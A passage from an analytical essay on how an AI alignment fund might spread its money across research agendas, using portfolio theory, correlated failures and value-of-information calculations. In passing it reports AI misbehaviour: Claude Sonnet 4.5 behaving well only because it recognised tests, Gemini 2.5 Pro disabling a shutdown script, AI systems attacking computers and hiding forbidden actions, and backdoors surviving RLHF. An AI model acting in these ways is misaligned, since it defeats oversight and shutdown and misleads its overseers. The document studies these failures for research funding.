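The logarithm is least believable where it makes the first dollar the most valuable, because half a research team may produce nothing. Suppose instead that an agenda is worth nothing until its funding $x$ passes a minimum $m$, and $\ln(x/m)$ after that. The table shows what 60 million dollars would achieve if the fund split it equally among one to five equally good agendas that nobody else funds.

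| Minimum (million dollars) | One agenda | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 10.8 | **12.4** |
| 10 | 1.8 | **2.2** | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | **1.1** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the fund should keep adding agendas until each one's share falls to about 2.7 times its minimum. If it runs out of agendas first, each gets more. With a minimum of 1 million dollars, for example, the fund should support all five agendas with 12 million each. It should support only one if the minimum is 20 million.

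The minimum funding an agenda needs depends on the kind of research. The Shallow Review counted three full-time people on the learning-theoretic agenda, so mathematical theory can apparently proceed with very small groups. An agenda that has to train large models needs engineers and a lot of computing power before it gets its first result. A funder could reasonably spread small grants across theory while making only one or two large grants for experiments.

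Projects can also be indivisible for practical reasons. *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which designs a pooled fund for drug development, notes that a fund with 10 million dollars can buy only three projects that cost 3 million each. In the running example, Expert A's 3.3 million dollars would not buy a sixth of programme N, because N can only be bought whole, for 20 million. Two funders could get around this by sharing the cost of a programme that neither wants to pay for alone.

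### Techniques that fail together

Backup works differently from diminishing returns, because its value depends on *when* techniques fail as well as how often. Take three techniques that each fail 30 percent of the time, and suppose that one working technique is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%$$

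Now suppose that a single condition weakens all three. It might be that good behaviour learned in training doesn't last in new situations. The condition has a probability of 0.2 and raises each technique's failure rate to 0.9. Otherwise the rate is 0.15. Each technique still fails 30 percent of the time overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), so tests of one technique at a time would show no difference. But the chance that all three fail is now

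$$0.2 \times 0.9^3 + 0.8 \times 0.15^3 = 14.9\%$$

This is more than five times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the shared condition.

Suppose the funder replaces the third technique with a worse one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons. The first two fail together 18 percent of the time, so the new set fails

$$(0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.15^2) \times 0.5 = 9\%$$

of the time. The unreliable technique is the better purchase. In fact, any unrelated technique that fails less than about 82 percent of the time would improve on the original third one, because that is how often the third fails once the first two have failed. Buying more techniques of the original kind is a slow remedy. The funder would need eight of them to get below 9 percent.

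#### Which techniques share weaknesses

No one has measured such conditions for alignment techniques, but Leonard Dung and Florian Mai made a first attempt at listing them in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, published in October 2025. They rated seven techniques against seven failure modes:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the loss of performance or money that the technique requires.
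- **Capability jumps:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard judging:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
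- **Dangerous generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
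| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a new model on the combined result. AI feedback replaces some human ratings with ratings by a model that follows written rules.

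The three methods closest to current practice share five failure modes, and two of them share a sixth, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than you would expect from three methods. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, which Dung and Mai cite, gives some experimental support for this worry. Three standard methods used together, including RLHF, did not remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger.

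Debate and representation engineering have only dangerous generalisation in common. They look like a good pair for the fund, since debate belongs to programme O and representation engineering is close to programme I.

The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text also disagree in places. According to the table, early deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text says that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two and is less promising than their conclusions suggest. The text also counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, whereas the table marks this as unclear. One passage says that early deception is the only weakness of representation engineering, but the table and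 another passage also list dangerous generalisation.

Counting a technique's failure modes also doesn't show how likely it is to fail. Scientist AI has only one definite "yes", for cost, but in a close race between companies that cost could be almost certain to prevent adoption. Dung and Mai suggest that public programmes may be better placed than companies to pursue such expensive methods. The funder needs to estimate how likely each condition is and how badly it would weaken each technique, as in the calculation with three techniques.

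#### Whether the techniques can work together

A backup technique is useful only if developers can use it alongside the main one. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong supervision and representation engineering fit easily into the way companies train models today. Debate and iterated amplification, in their original form, were designed for models that acquire their abilities and their alignment in the same process, but companies now teach most abilities before they align the model. Scientist AI needs a different kind of system. It might still serve as a guardrail that checks an ordinary AI agent's actions, but researchers would have to test this.

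A technique can also be useful as a backup. For example, it isn't clear whether models trained by today's methods will come to resist shutdown. If they do, developers would benefit from having another training method ready, even if they had no reason to use it before. Funding a backup makes sense only if developers would notice the problem in time to switch.

### How programme N can come back

The fund excluded N after adding up the scores of the programmes in each portfolio. Adding scores counts a disaster twice if two programmes would each have prevented it, which happens more often when the programmes succeed and fail under the same conditions.

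In S3, where powerful systems come late and work on other principles, programmes I and O both depend on researchers adapting today's methods to unfamiliar systems. Suppose that 20 of O's 30 points there (another invented number) come from preventing disasters that programme I would prevent anyway, and that no other programmes overlap. The portfolio IOT then scores 85 instead of 105, while ITN still scores 95.

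| Portfolio | S1: soon and easy | S2: soon and hard | S3: late and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIO | 105 | 75 | 45 |
| PIT | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| IOT | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| ITN | 35 | 55 | 95 |

These four portfolios remain, and N is now borderline. N returns if the overlap exceeds 10 points, because IOT then scores lower than ITN in S3. Programme I is in every remaining portfolio. O drops out because it duplicates part of Programme I's work.

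Whether the fund should buy N still depends on how likely it thinks each scenario is. If the two "soon" scenarios are equally likely, ITN has the highest expected value only when the probability of S3 is above about 71 percent. Expert B puts it at 80 percent and would now choose ITN over IOT, by 85 points to 82. Expert A would still choose PIO.

The overlap could easily be smaller, because debate and representation engineering looked complementary in Dung and Mai's ratings. The fund has no measurement of the overlap, so it should keep the added scores as its working figures and also ask its experts about each pair of programmes: "If this one had failed, how likely would the other have been to fail too?"

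### Pooled drug funds

Drug development has a well-developed theory of spreading bets. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques*, start from a hypothetical drug that costs 200 million dollars to develop over ten years and has a 5 percent chance of success. Few investors would accept a 95 percent chance of losing everything. A "megafund" with 30 billion dollars could pay for 150 such projects, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be

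$$1 - 0.95^{150} = 99.95\%$$

That figure assumes the projects are independent, which Fernandez and colleagues describe as extremely unlikely. They assume a correlation of 20 percent between projects in their main simulation, which models a fund for cancer drugs. They expect a fund that covered many diseases to do better, because cancer drugs often act on the same biochemical pathways.

*Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, by Lo and Siah, simulates a fund that buys 23 early drug projects for rare diseases, and shows how the result changes with the correlation between the projects' chances of passing each stage of testing.

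| | No correlation | Correlation of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return to shareholders | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| Chance that shareholders lose money | 10.9% | 24.4% |
| Chance of an annual return above 25% | 6.7% | 20.2% |

Correlation more than doubles the chance of a loss but triples the chance of a very high return, and the average return falls only a little. Lo and Siah found no historical estimates of the correlation between drug projects, so even in this field the correlation, which is the most important number, has to be assumed.

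Correlated failures are a bigger problem for alignment funders than for drug investors. Two successful drugs earn roughly twice as much as one, so a run of successes makes up for a run of failures. If one working safety technique is enough, a second adds little. In the example with three techniques, an average of 2.1 work whether or not their failures are correlated, but correlation lowers the chance that at least one works from 97.3 to 85.1 percent.

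Data on real drugs show how to choose nearly independent projects. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, drew random portfolios from a database of past projects. A single drug had a 79 percent chance of not winning approval. With 20 drugs, the chance of no approvals was under 1 percent, about what independence would give (0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.9%). Conter and Ion then built portfolios by picking biological targets at random and buying every drug aimed at each one. These portfolios had a worse balance of return and risk in every year, because drugs with the same target tend to succeed or fail together.

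Alignment projects can share an assumption, much as drug projects can share a target. Five grants for probes that all assume models represent deception in a stable, readable way are close to a single bet. A fund could record the main assumption behind each proposal and limit how much money depends on any one of them. Cho and colleagues include a similar limit in their design for a $12.5 billion drug fund. The fund divides projects into 32 categories by disease area and stage of development, and each category's share must be within two percentage points of an equal share.

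### The case for concentrating

Some good research groups need a critical mass. In one group, theorists, engineers and experimenters can correct one another's mistakes, and a large group can afford equipment that no member could buy alone. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is a concentrated bet on this idea. Scarce talent strengthens the case for concentrating money. If only ten people can lead work on an agenda, funding five rival groups may leave each with two.

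Managing many projects is also hard. Fernandez and colleagues report that venture capital returns peaked for funds of 100 to 250 million dollars and fell for funds above 500 million. They point to the complexity of running many different projects and to adverse selection, as larger funds attract more mediocre proposals. A 60-million-dollar alignment fund is much smaller than these, but its few grantmakers might still understand three programmes much better than thirty.

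According to the blog Owl Posting, the drug company Centessa combined ten small companies with largely unrelated drugs in 2021. It soon began closing them, and by 2023 it had given up the model to concentrate on one type of drug for sleep disorders. Eli Lilly bought it in early 2026 for 6.3 billion dollars. The outcome seems to favor concentration, but starting broadly may have helped Centessa find that type of drug, since narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, was among the diseases it started with.

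BridgeBio has kept to the portfolio approach. Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, present it as a working example and stress the low correlation between its projects. (Kumar founded the company, and Lo has promoted pooled funds since 2012.) Yet when its leading drug failed a major test in 2021, its shares fell 72 percent in a day, although it had four other drugs in clinical trials. Investors evidently thought most of its value lay in one project. The drug did well in a later stage of the same trial and won approval, so the sell-off was at least partly a mistake. A funder should still look at how expected value is distributed across its grants, because many small grants beside one huge one provide little diversification.

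The best reason to concentrate the money is that one agenda is clearly better than the others. If one agenda were a hundred times as useful as each of the other four, the logarithmic rule would give it 96 percent of the money. The gaps between the fund's scores are far smaller, and scores for the leading agenda tend to be too high.

### Neglected approaches and worldviews

Supporters of neglected approaches argue that the field has explored only a small part of what might work. If 100 unexplored ideas each had an independent 1 percent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one was crucial would be 63 percent ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The arithmetic is right, but it is little guide to what a grant would achieve. With 60 million dollars, the fund could give each idea 600,000 dollars, which may be less than some need. A crucial idea might also fail for lack of skilled people. And the ideas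 would not be independent if many of them relied on the same theory of how future systems will work.

Alignment research has no equivalent of a clinical trial, so a funder with 100 small projects might fund a good answer without recognising it. This favours neglected ideas that would produce a clear early result, and ideas that would still work if the leading approaches failed.

Karnofsky's *worldview diversification* is a broader argument for spreading money. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as work for the global poor, for farm animals or against global catastrophes. The foundation put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than backing only its best guess.

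The main argument for spreading the money combines uncertainty with diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that, for causes like risks from advanced AI, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten options, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary option, putting everything into the best one does 10 units (5 × 2), while spreading the money equally does 14 (5 + 9). In this example, putting everything into the best option does more good only if that option is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

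Karnofsky also imagines people with different values agreeing, before they know who will be rich, that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. The rich person would then do about half as much good, by their own standards, as if they had spent everything on their favourite cause, but everybody else would do far better. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) developed this into a plan for dividing the foundation's capital into "buckets", based partly on how credible each worldview is and partly on such fairness agreements.

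The fairness argument is weak for alignment because experts A and B both want to prevent a catastrophe and disagree about facts. If expert A is wrong about timelines, money spent on expert A's favourite programme doesn't satisfy anyone's values. The argument from diminishing returns does apply, and so does Karnofsky's point about keeping options open, since a foundation with staff and contacts in several areas can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best. A fund that can afford only three programmes could apply this by paying a part-time adviser to follow N without funding N itself.

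### Errors that studies share

Studies, like techniques, can all fail for the same reason. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each offer evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The papers look convincing together, but they may all assume the same theory of how models behave, in which case one mistake in that theory could undermine all ten.

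A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer starts with a 50 percent chance that the system is scheming. A favourable paper is certain if the system is safe and has a 50 percent chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones reduce the chance of scheming to

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.1\%$$

Now add a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers come out favourable whatever the truth is. The chance of scheming is then

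$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9.2\%$$

This is about ninety times as high, even though every paper may have reported its results correctly. Additional papers based on the same theory could never bring the figure below about 9.1 percent, but one additional favourable paper of the same strength that did not depend on the theory would cut it to 4.8 percent.

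Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error: the AI agents that do the research, the people who review it, and the methods and concepts they all use. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are clearly linked, but a group of papers can also depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns a kind of deception that many earlier papers treated as out of scope, all those papers become unreliable at once.

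Automation could make the problem worse. Human researchers share teachers and reading, but copies of one AI model share weights, training data and training process. If a fund supported P, I and T and the same model did most of the research in all three, the agendas would have a common source of mistakes. The fund could ask each programme to use a different developer's model, although those models may have learned from much of the same text. It could also set aside money for people to check the key assumptions by another method.

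Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams used in safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Drawing one for three programmes would take little work, and an expert could point out missing links. But they also list dividing resources between research directions as a task that people find hard to check. A funder who asks an AI model how to spread the money should therefore get a second opinion from someone who doesn't rely on the same sources.

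## What to find out first, and when to move the money

The fund doesn't have to choose its three programmes today. It could first try to find out which future is coming. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the fund learns something before it chooses. If $v(x)$ is the score of portfolio $x$ and $y$ is what the fund learns, then

$$\text{VOI} = E_y\Big[\max_x E[v(x) \mid y]\Big] - \max_x E[v(x)]$$

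The term before the minus sign is for a fund that sees the finding and then picks the best portfolio for it, and the term after is for a fund that picks now and must keep the same portfolio in every future.

If the three scenarios are equally likely, the fund can expect at most 81.7 points now, by choosing either PIO or IOT. The table shows how many points it could expect if it learned something before choosing.

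| What the fund learns | What it then buys | Expected score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | PIO or IOT | 81.7 | – |
| Which scenario is coming | PIO in S1, IOT in S2 and S3 | (105 + 80 + 105) / 3 = 96.7 | 15 |
| Only whether alignment is hard | PIO if easy, IOT if hard | (105 + 80 + 105) / 3 = 96.7 | 15 |
| Only whether the timeline is short | PIO if short, IOT if long | (105 + 75 + 105) / 3 = 95 | 13.3 |

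Knowing whether alignment is hard is worth as much to the fund as knowing exactly which scenario will occur. IOT is the best portfolio in both hard scenarios, so once the fund knows that alignment is hard, even a perfect forecast of the date would not change its choice.

Information that can't change the choice has no value here, even if it changes how well the fund expects to do. For example, if 20 of O's 30 points in S3 duplicate I's work, the fund's best expected score drops from 81.7 to 75. But if the scenarios are equally likely, no portfolio beats IOT with or without this overlap, so finding out is worth nothing to the fund. Expert B would switch to ITN if the overlap were real, so at even odds of overlap, finding out is worth 1.5 points to expert B. This is why general rules about which information is worth most are hard to find. As *Value of information and portfolio decision analysis*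 notes, the answer usually depends on the decision.

### An imperfect test

No experiment will show for certain whether alignment is hard. The fund could pay researchers to train a model on long real-world tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most, and look for signs that it seeks power. Suppose this test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether alignment is easy or hard.

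1. The test comes back "easy" with probability 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. The probability of S1 is then 2/3, and S2 and S3 have 1/6 each. PIO is the best choice, with an expected score of 93.3.
2. It comes back "hard" with probability 0.6. The probability of S1 is then 1/9, and S2 and S3 have 4/9 each. IOT is the best choice, with an expected score of 88.9.
3. Before the test, the fund can therefore expect 0.4 × 93.3 + 0.6 × 88.9 = 90.7 points. That is 9 more than it gets by choosing now.

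A real test would probably make more mistakes when alignment is hard, because a system that hides its goals can look well-behaved. If the test were right 95 percent of the time when alignment is easy but only half the time when alignment is hard, it would be worth 6.75 points.

The value also depends on how undecided the fund is.

| | Equal probabilities | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the scenario | 15 | 10 | 4.5 |
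| Test of difficulty, 80 percent accurate | 9 | 4.4 | 0 |

Expert B would buy IOT whatever the test showed. The test would have to be right about 88 percent of the time to change that decision. Before paying for a study, a fund can ask each board member what they would do after each possible result. If no member's choice would depend on the result, the fund can skip the study.

### What waiting costs

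While the fund waits for the test, its programmes stand still. If the delay destroys a share $d$ of their value, waiting pays only when

$$(1 - d) \times 90.7 > 81.7$$

which means that $d$ must be below about 9.9 percent. If powerful systems are four years away, a one-year delay uses up a quarter of the time, so the fund would probably do better to buy now.

But the fund doesn't have to delay everything. It will buy I and O whatever the test shows, so it can pay for those two today and hold back only the last 20 million dollars, which will go to P or T. After the test, that last programme is worth 30.7 points on average, compared with 21.7 if the fund chooses now. Waiting is then better as long as the delay reduces the last programme's value by less than about 29 percent (9 / 30.7). If the delay does no harm in S3, where there is plenty of time, the fund could accept a loss of up to 49 percent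 in the other two scenarios. This is a much easier condition to meet. It is useful to find out which agendas are borderline because those are the only ones worth delaying.

### Better estimates, or better use of the old ones

The fund could also spend money on getting more reliable scores. Keisler (2004), in *Value of information in portfolio decision analysis*, used simulated portfolios to find out how much of the benefit of analysis comes from this. In the strategies he tested, the funder ranked every project by expected value per dollar and funded them in order, funded any project whose ratio passed a threshold, or used triage rules to decide which projects to examine more closely. Keisler compared these strategies with funding at random. Ranking projects and funding them in order often added more value than the more expensive step of refining the estimates. Thresholds and triage were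 useful but not robust.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a funder can fund three of ten projects. Part of each project's value is visible now, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an independent, equally variable part becomes visible only after a study. Ranking on what is visible now gains about 10.7 points per project over a random choice. Ranking on both parts gains about 15.1. The study doubles the information but adds only 4.4 points, because the combined standard deviation rises only to 14.1 ($\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$).

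This is encouraging for a fund that can't afford much research of its own, but it may not hold for alignment. Random choice is a weak baseline, and experts agree so little about alignment proposals that the visible part may be small. If the visible part's standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, with the same total variation, ranking alone would gain 5.3 points and the study would add another 9.7. The study's gain assumes that it can uncover the hidden part, which for many agendas means doing some of the research.

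### Funding in stages

Drug developers try a compound on a few people and pay for a large trial only if the early results justify it. An alignment funder can similarly make a small first grant, write down a test and a date before the work starts, and then decide whether to expand the programme, hold it at its current size or stop.

The value of funding a programme in stages depends on how accurate the review between stages is. Suppose a programme costs 20 million dollars and has a 40 percent chance of being worth 50 points and a 60 percent chance of being worth 5, for an average of 23. The fund could instead get a reliable 1 point per million dollars elsewhere. If it spends 4 million on a first stage, holds a review that is right 80 percent of the time, and moves the other 16 million elsewhere after a bad review, it can expect 25.6 points. If the review is right only half the time and the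 fund still follows it, it can expect 19.5 points, which is less than the 23 it could expect from funding the whole programme at the start.

The best funding pattern also depends on what the funder wants. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) models a funder that can drop projects after an interim evaluation. Such a funder should start many projects and abandon most of them if it wants as many exceptional ones as possible, but choose fewer at the start and fund them for the long term if it wants the highest total value. These aims conflict most when early evaluations are very uncertain but soon become accurate. *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024) attributes part of the total value lost by pursuing exceptional projects to the cost of evaluating so many candidates, and part to the money spent on projects that are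 later abandoned.

Researchers can test fixes for known failures within days, so a funder could reasonably start many of these projects and drop most of them. In theoretical research, a year's work may not make the evaluation of a project much more accurate, so a funder who took this approach would pay to start many projects and still have to guess which ones to continue.

Parkkali extended the model to projects of different sizes and found that conditional funding for large projects can help control a portfolio's risk. With small projects, more conditional funding made the portfolio riskier, though Parkkali attributes this partly to the model's rigidity. These results are some reason to release money in stages for a 20-million-dollar programme but not for small grants.

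Public funders rarely do any of this, and tend to leave researchers alone after making a grant. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, is an exception. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, describe how its staff can abandon a project or shrink or extend its budget and timeline. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. This gives one person a lot of power, so it works best when the manager understands the research well, and alignment has few such people to spare.

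Fixing the test in advance leaves less to judgement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat all the participants in the company's public reward programme combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as met in October, after comparing the method with reward programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and jailbreaks are easier to count than most things in alignment, but outsiders can still ask whether the evidence meets the stated goal.

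The conditions on the last 52 million dollars of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution concern hiring and computing power rather than research results. They protect the funder from paying for an organisation that can't use the money, but they would also release it to a fully staffed group whose theorems had led nowhere. A research test would have been hard to write, and probably impossible in the six weeks between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Later funders may have to write one, because Resolution plans to seek larger sums once it can demonstrate success.

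### How two laboratories moved their interpretability researchers

Interpretability is the best-documented case of alignment researchers changing course. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why it had given up trying to fully reverse engineer networks and moved to pragmatic interpretability. The team based much of its reasoning on its experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few parts from a long list, in the hope that each part has a clear meaning.

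The team had spent much of 2024 on this tool. They improved how accurately the parts could reconstruct the original activity, but they couldn't say what a given improvement was good for. They learned more from trying to use the tool. They had expected a detector built from the parts to work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly.

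Meanwhile, simpler methods were proving useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic then subtracted the internal pattern associated with noticing a test, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler method.

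Google DeepMind's team kept its people and most of its tools. Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, and they don't think that ambitious reverse engineering should stop. They say only that the field was investing too much in it. (In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda went further and called the most ambitious version of the idea probably dead.)

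The team's case rests partly on the assumptions that timelines may well be fairly short and that the first dangerous systems will look somewhat like today's language models. The team accepts that someone who expects very different systems might prefer more basic science. So expert B could believe every result about sparse autoencoders and still want to fund reverse engineering. A funder who copied the team's decision without sharing its timelines would be making a mistake.

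Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar move on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to explain fully how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A full explanation had proved difficult, but much of the team's reasoning for the change concerns new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor what it writes may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

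The team still does some basic research on how models think and how training carries over to new situations. Tools that translate internal activity into text are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

In the fund's terms, Google DeepMind mainly lowered the score of one method after testing it. Anthropic mainly raised the score of quick work because the problems had arrived. The arrival of those problems is little evidence about whether reverse engineering would succeed with more time.

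#### What the critics replied

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to its style of reasoning, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been worse scientists if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and they want some of the field to do it, but they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because it is enjoyable.

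*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that measuring interpretability by its results on tasks will crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and researchers who do it have to beat methods that skip that work. The projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods, whether or not they explained anything.

New evidence also suggests that reverse engineering may be easier than it seemed. Ten months after the Google DeepMind post, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the last layer of an early image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. If this holds for today's language models, sparse autoencoders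 were a poor solution to a problem that hardly existed, and their failure was weak evidence against the larger goal of reverse engineering.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the company's work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Being able to read a neuron also doesn't yet let researchers predict harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it, which was the original aim. The essay is a good reason to pay for a test on a large model, but not yet to move the researchers back.

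### What would be a fair test

Nanda and colleagues now tie their projects to "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real goal and which researchers can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good only if success on it would make you believe the real goal was closer. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model openly reasons "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies strategically.

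**Interpretability.** In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, a model was given a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal were asked to find it. A funder could give a second team the same model and the same amount of time, but limit them to prompting the model and reading its answers. The comparison matters because simple methods are often enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, Google DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. To meet the objection about understanding, the funder could also give credit for explanations that correctly predict what a model will do in a new situation.

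**Scalable oversight.** The funder could have experts plant errors in difficult pieces of work, then count how many errors non-experts catch with and without a debate between AI systems. Some of the debaters should try to mislead the non-experts. One good result wouldn't prove much, because the method has to keep working as the debaters get stronger. The funder should therefore repeat the test with each new generation of models and check whether the advantage from debate shrinks.

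**Theory.** In its first stage, programme T could aim for a theorem whose assumptions experimenters can check on a real training run. A benchmark is the wrong test for this work. A proof that no such theorem is possible should also count as a pass, because the fund would then know to spend the other 16 million dollars elsewhere. Resolution includes finding obstacles to alignment among its aims. If only positive results earned more money, theorists would have a reason to choose assumptions that make the proof easy.

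Deadlines have to suit the kind of research. Nanda and colleagues try to get good evidence within two weeks on whether a new direction is promising, and advise researchers who have found nothing useful by their deadline to extend it only once. They accept that work on new architectures needs longer, which matters for programme N.

### Stopping too early and never stopping

*Funding Risky Research* describes how messenger RNA, the technology behind the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, was a risky agenda that struggled for support before it succeeded. The case is a good reason not to give up on an agenda too early, but it is a poor guide to how long a funder should wait, because people rarely write histories of agendas that struggled just as long and produced nothing.

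Repeated reviews are especially hard on slow work. Suppose a good agenda is reviewed every year, and each time there is an 80 percent chance that the reviewers recognise it is good. If one bad review ends the funding, only 33 percent of good agendas survive five years (0.8⁵). If it takes two bad reviews in a row, 87 percent survive. But a bad agenda, which reviewers also identify correctly 80 percent of the time, then gets money for an average of 2.8 years instead of 1.25. That extra funding is cheap for a small theory group, but it may not be for a programme that trains large models. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent from one review to the next. Reviewers who don't understand the theory this year won't understand it next year either, so the fund should replace some of them.

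The opposite failure is to keep funding an agenda because the next result always seems close. One critic of interpretability, commenting on the Google DeepMind post, thought that its disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable and that the field had let one approach dominate for years. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the team's own account supports part of the complaint, since its researchers could keep improving their reconstruction figures without learning whether the tool was useful. A funder can guard against this by agreeing with the researchers at the start on a result that would make them both stop.

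Moving money also loses work each time, because experienced people leave and a new team needs months or years to learn what the old one knew. Suppose the fund is funding IOT and could still replace T with P, but would lose 5 points of work by switching. With the probability of S2 fixed at one third, P becomes the better programme once the probability of S1 passes 33 percent, but the fund should switch only when it passes about 39 percent. If the fund had started with P, it should move to T only when the probability of S1 fell below about 27 percent. Between 27 and 39 percent, it should keep the programme it has, even if each new forecast makes the other look slightly better.

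Both laboratories avoided most of this cost by giving the same researchers new problems that needed similar skills. An outside funder that ends a grant can't reassign the team, which usually breaks up. If the agenda is as small as the learning-theoretic one, the funder can keep a few people on instead, which would cost very little compared with a 20-million-dollar programme.

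## Whether the method improves decisions: the record in drug and energy research

Working through these steps would take a fund several months and a lot of experts' time. The fund could instead hire a few well-informed people and let them choose. The extra work is worthwhile only if it leads to better results than those people would reach on their own.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning similar organisations to use either the method or their own discretion, then counting their successes years later. No one seems to have run one, partly because it would have to be enormous. Suppose 10 percent of drug projects succeed when managers use their discretion and 15 percent succeed with a structured method. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need

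$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680 \text{ projects}$$

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted 2,092 drugs that 18 leading companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022. The experiment would have needed about two-thirds of those drugs.

The evidence that does exist is much weaker.

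| Case | What it compares | Measure of success | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmithKline Beecham | One set of projects before and after a new allocation | Estimated value | Very weak |
| AstraZeneca | One company in two periods | Share of drugs that passed their trials | Weak |
| Decision conferences | Usually nothing | Shared understanding and commitment | Very weak |
| US energy research | Nothing | None | None so far |
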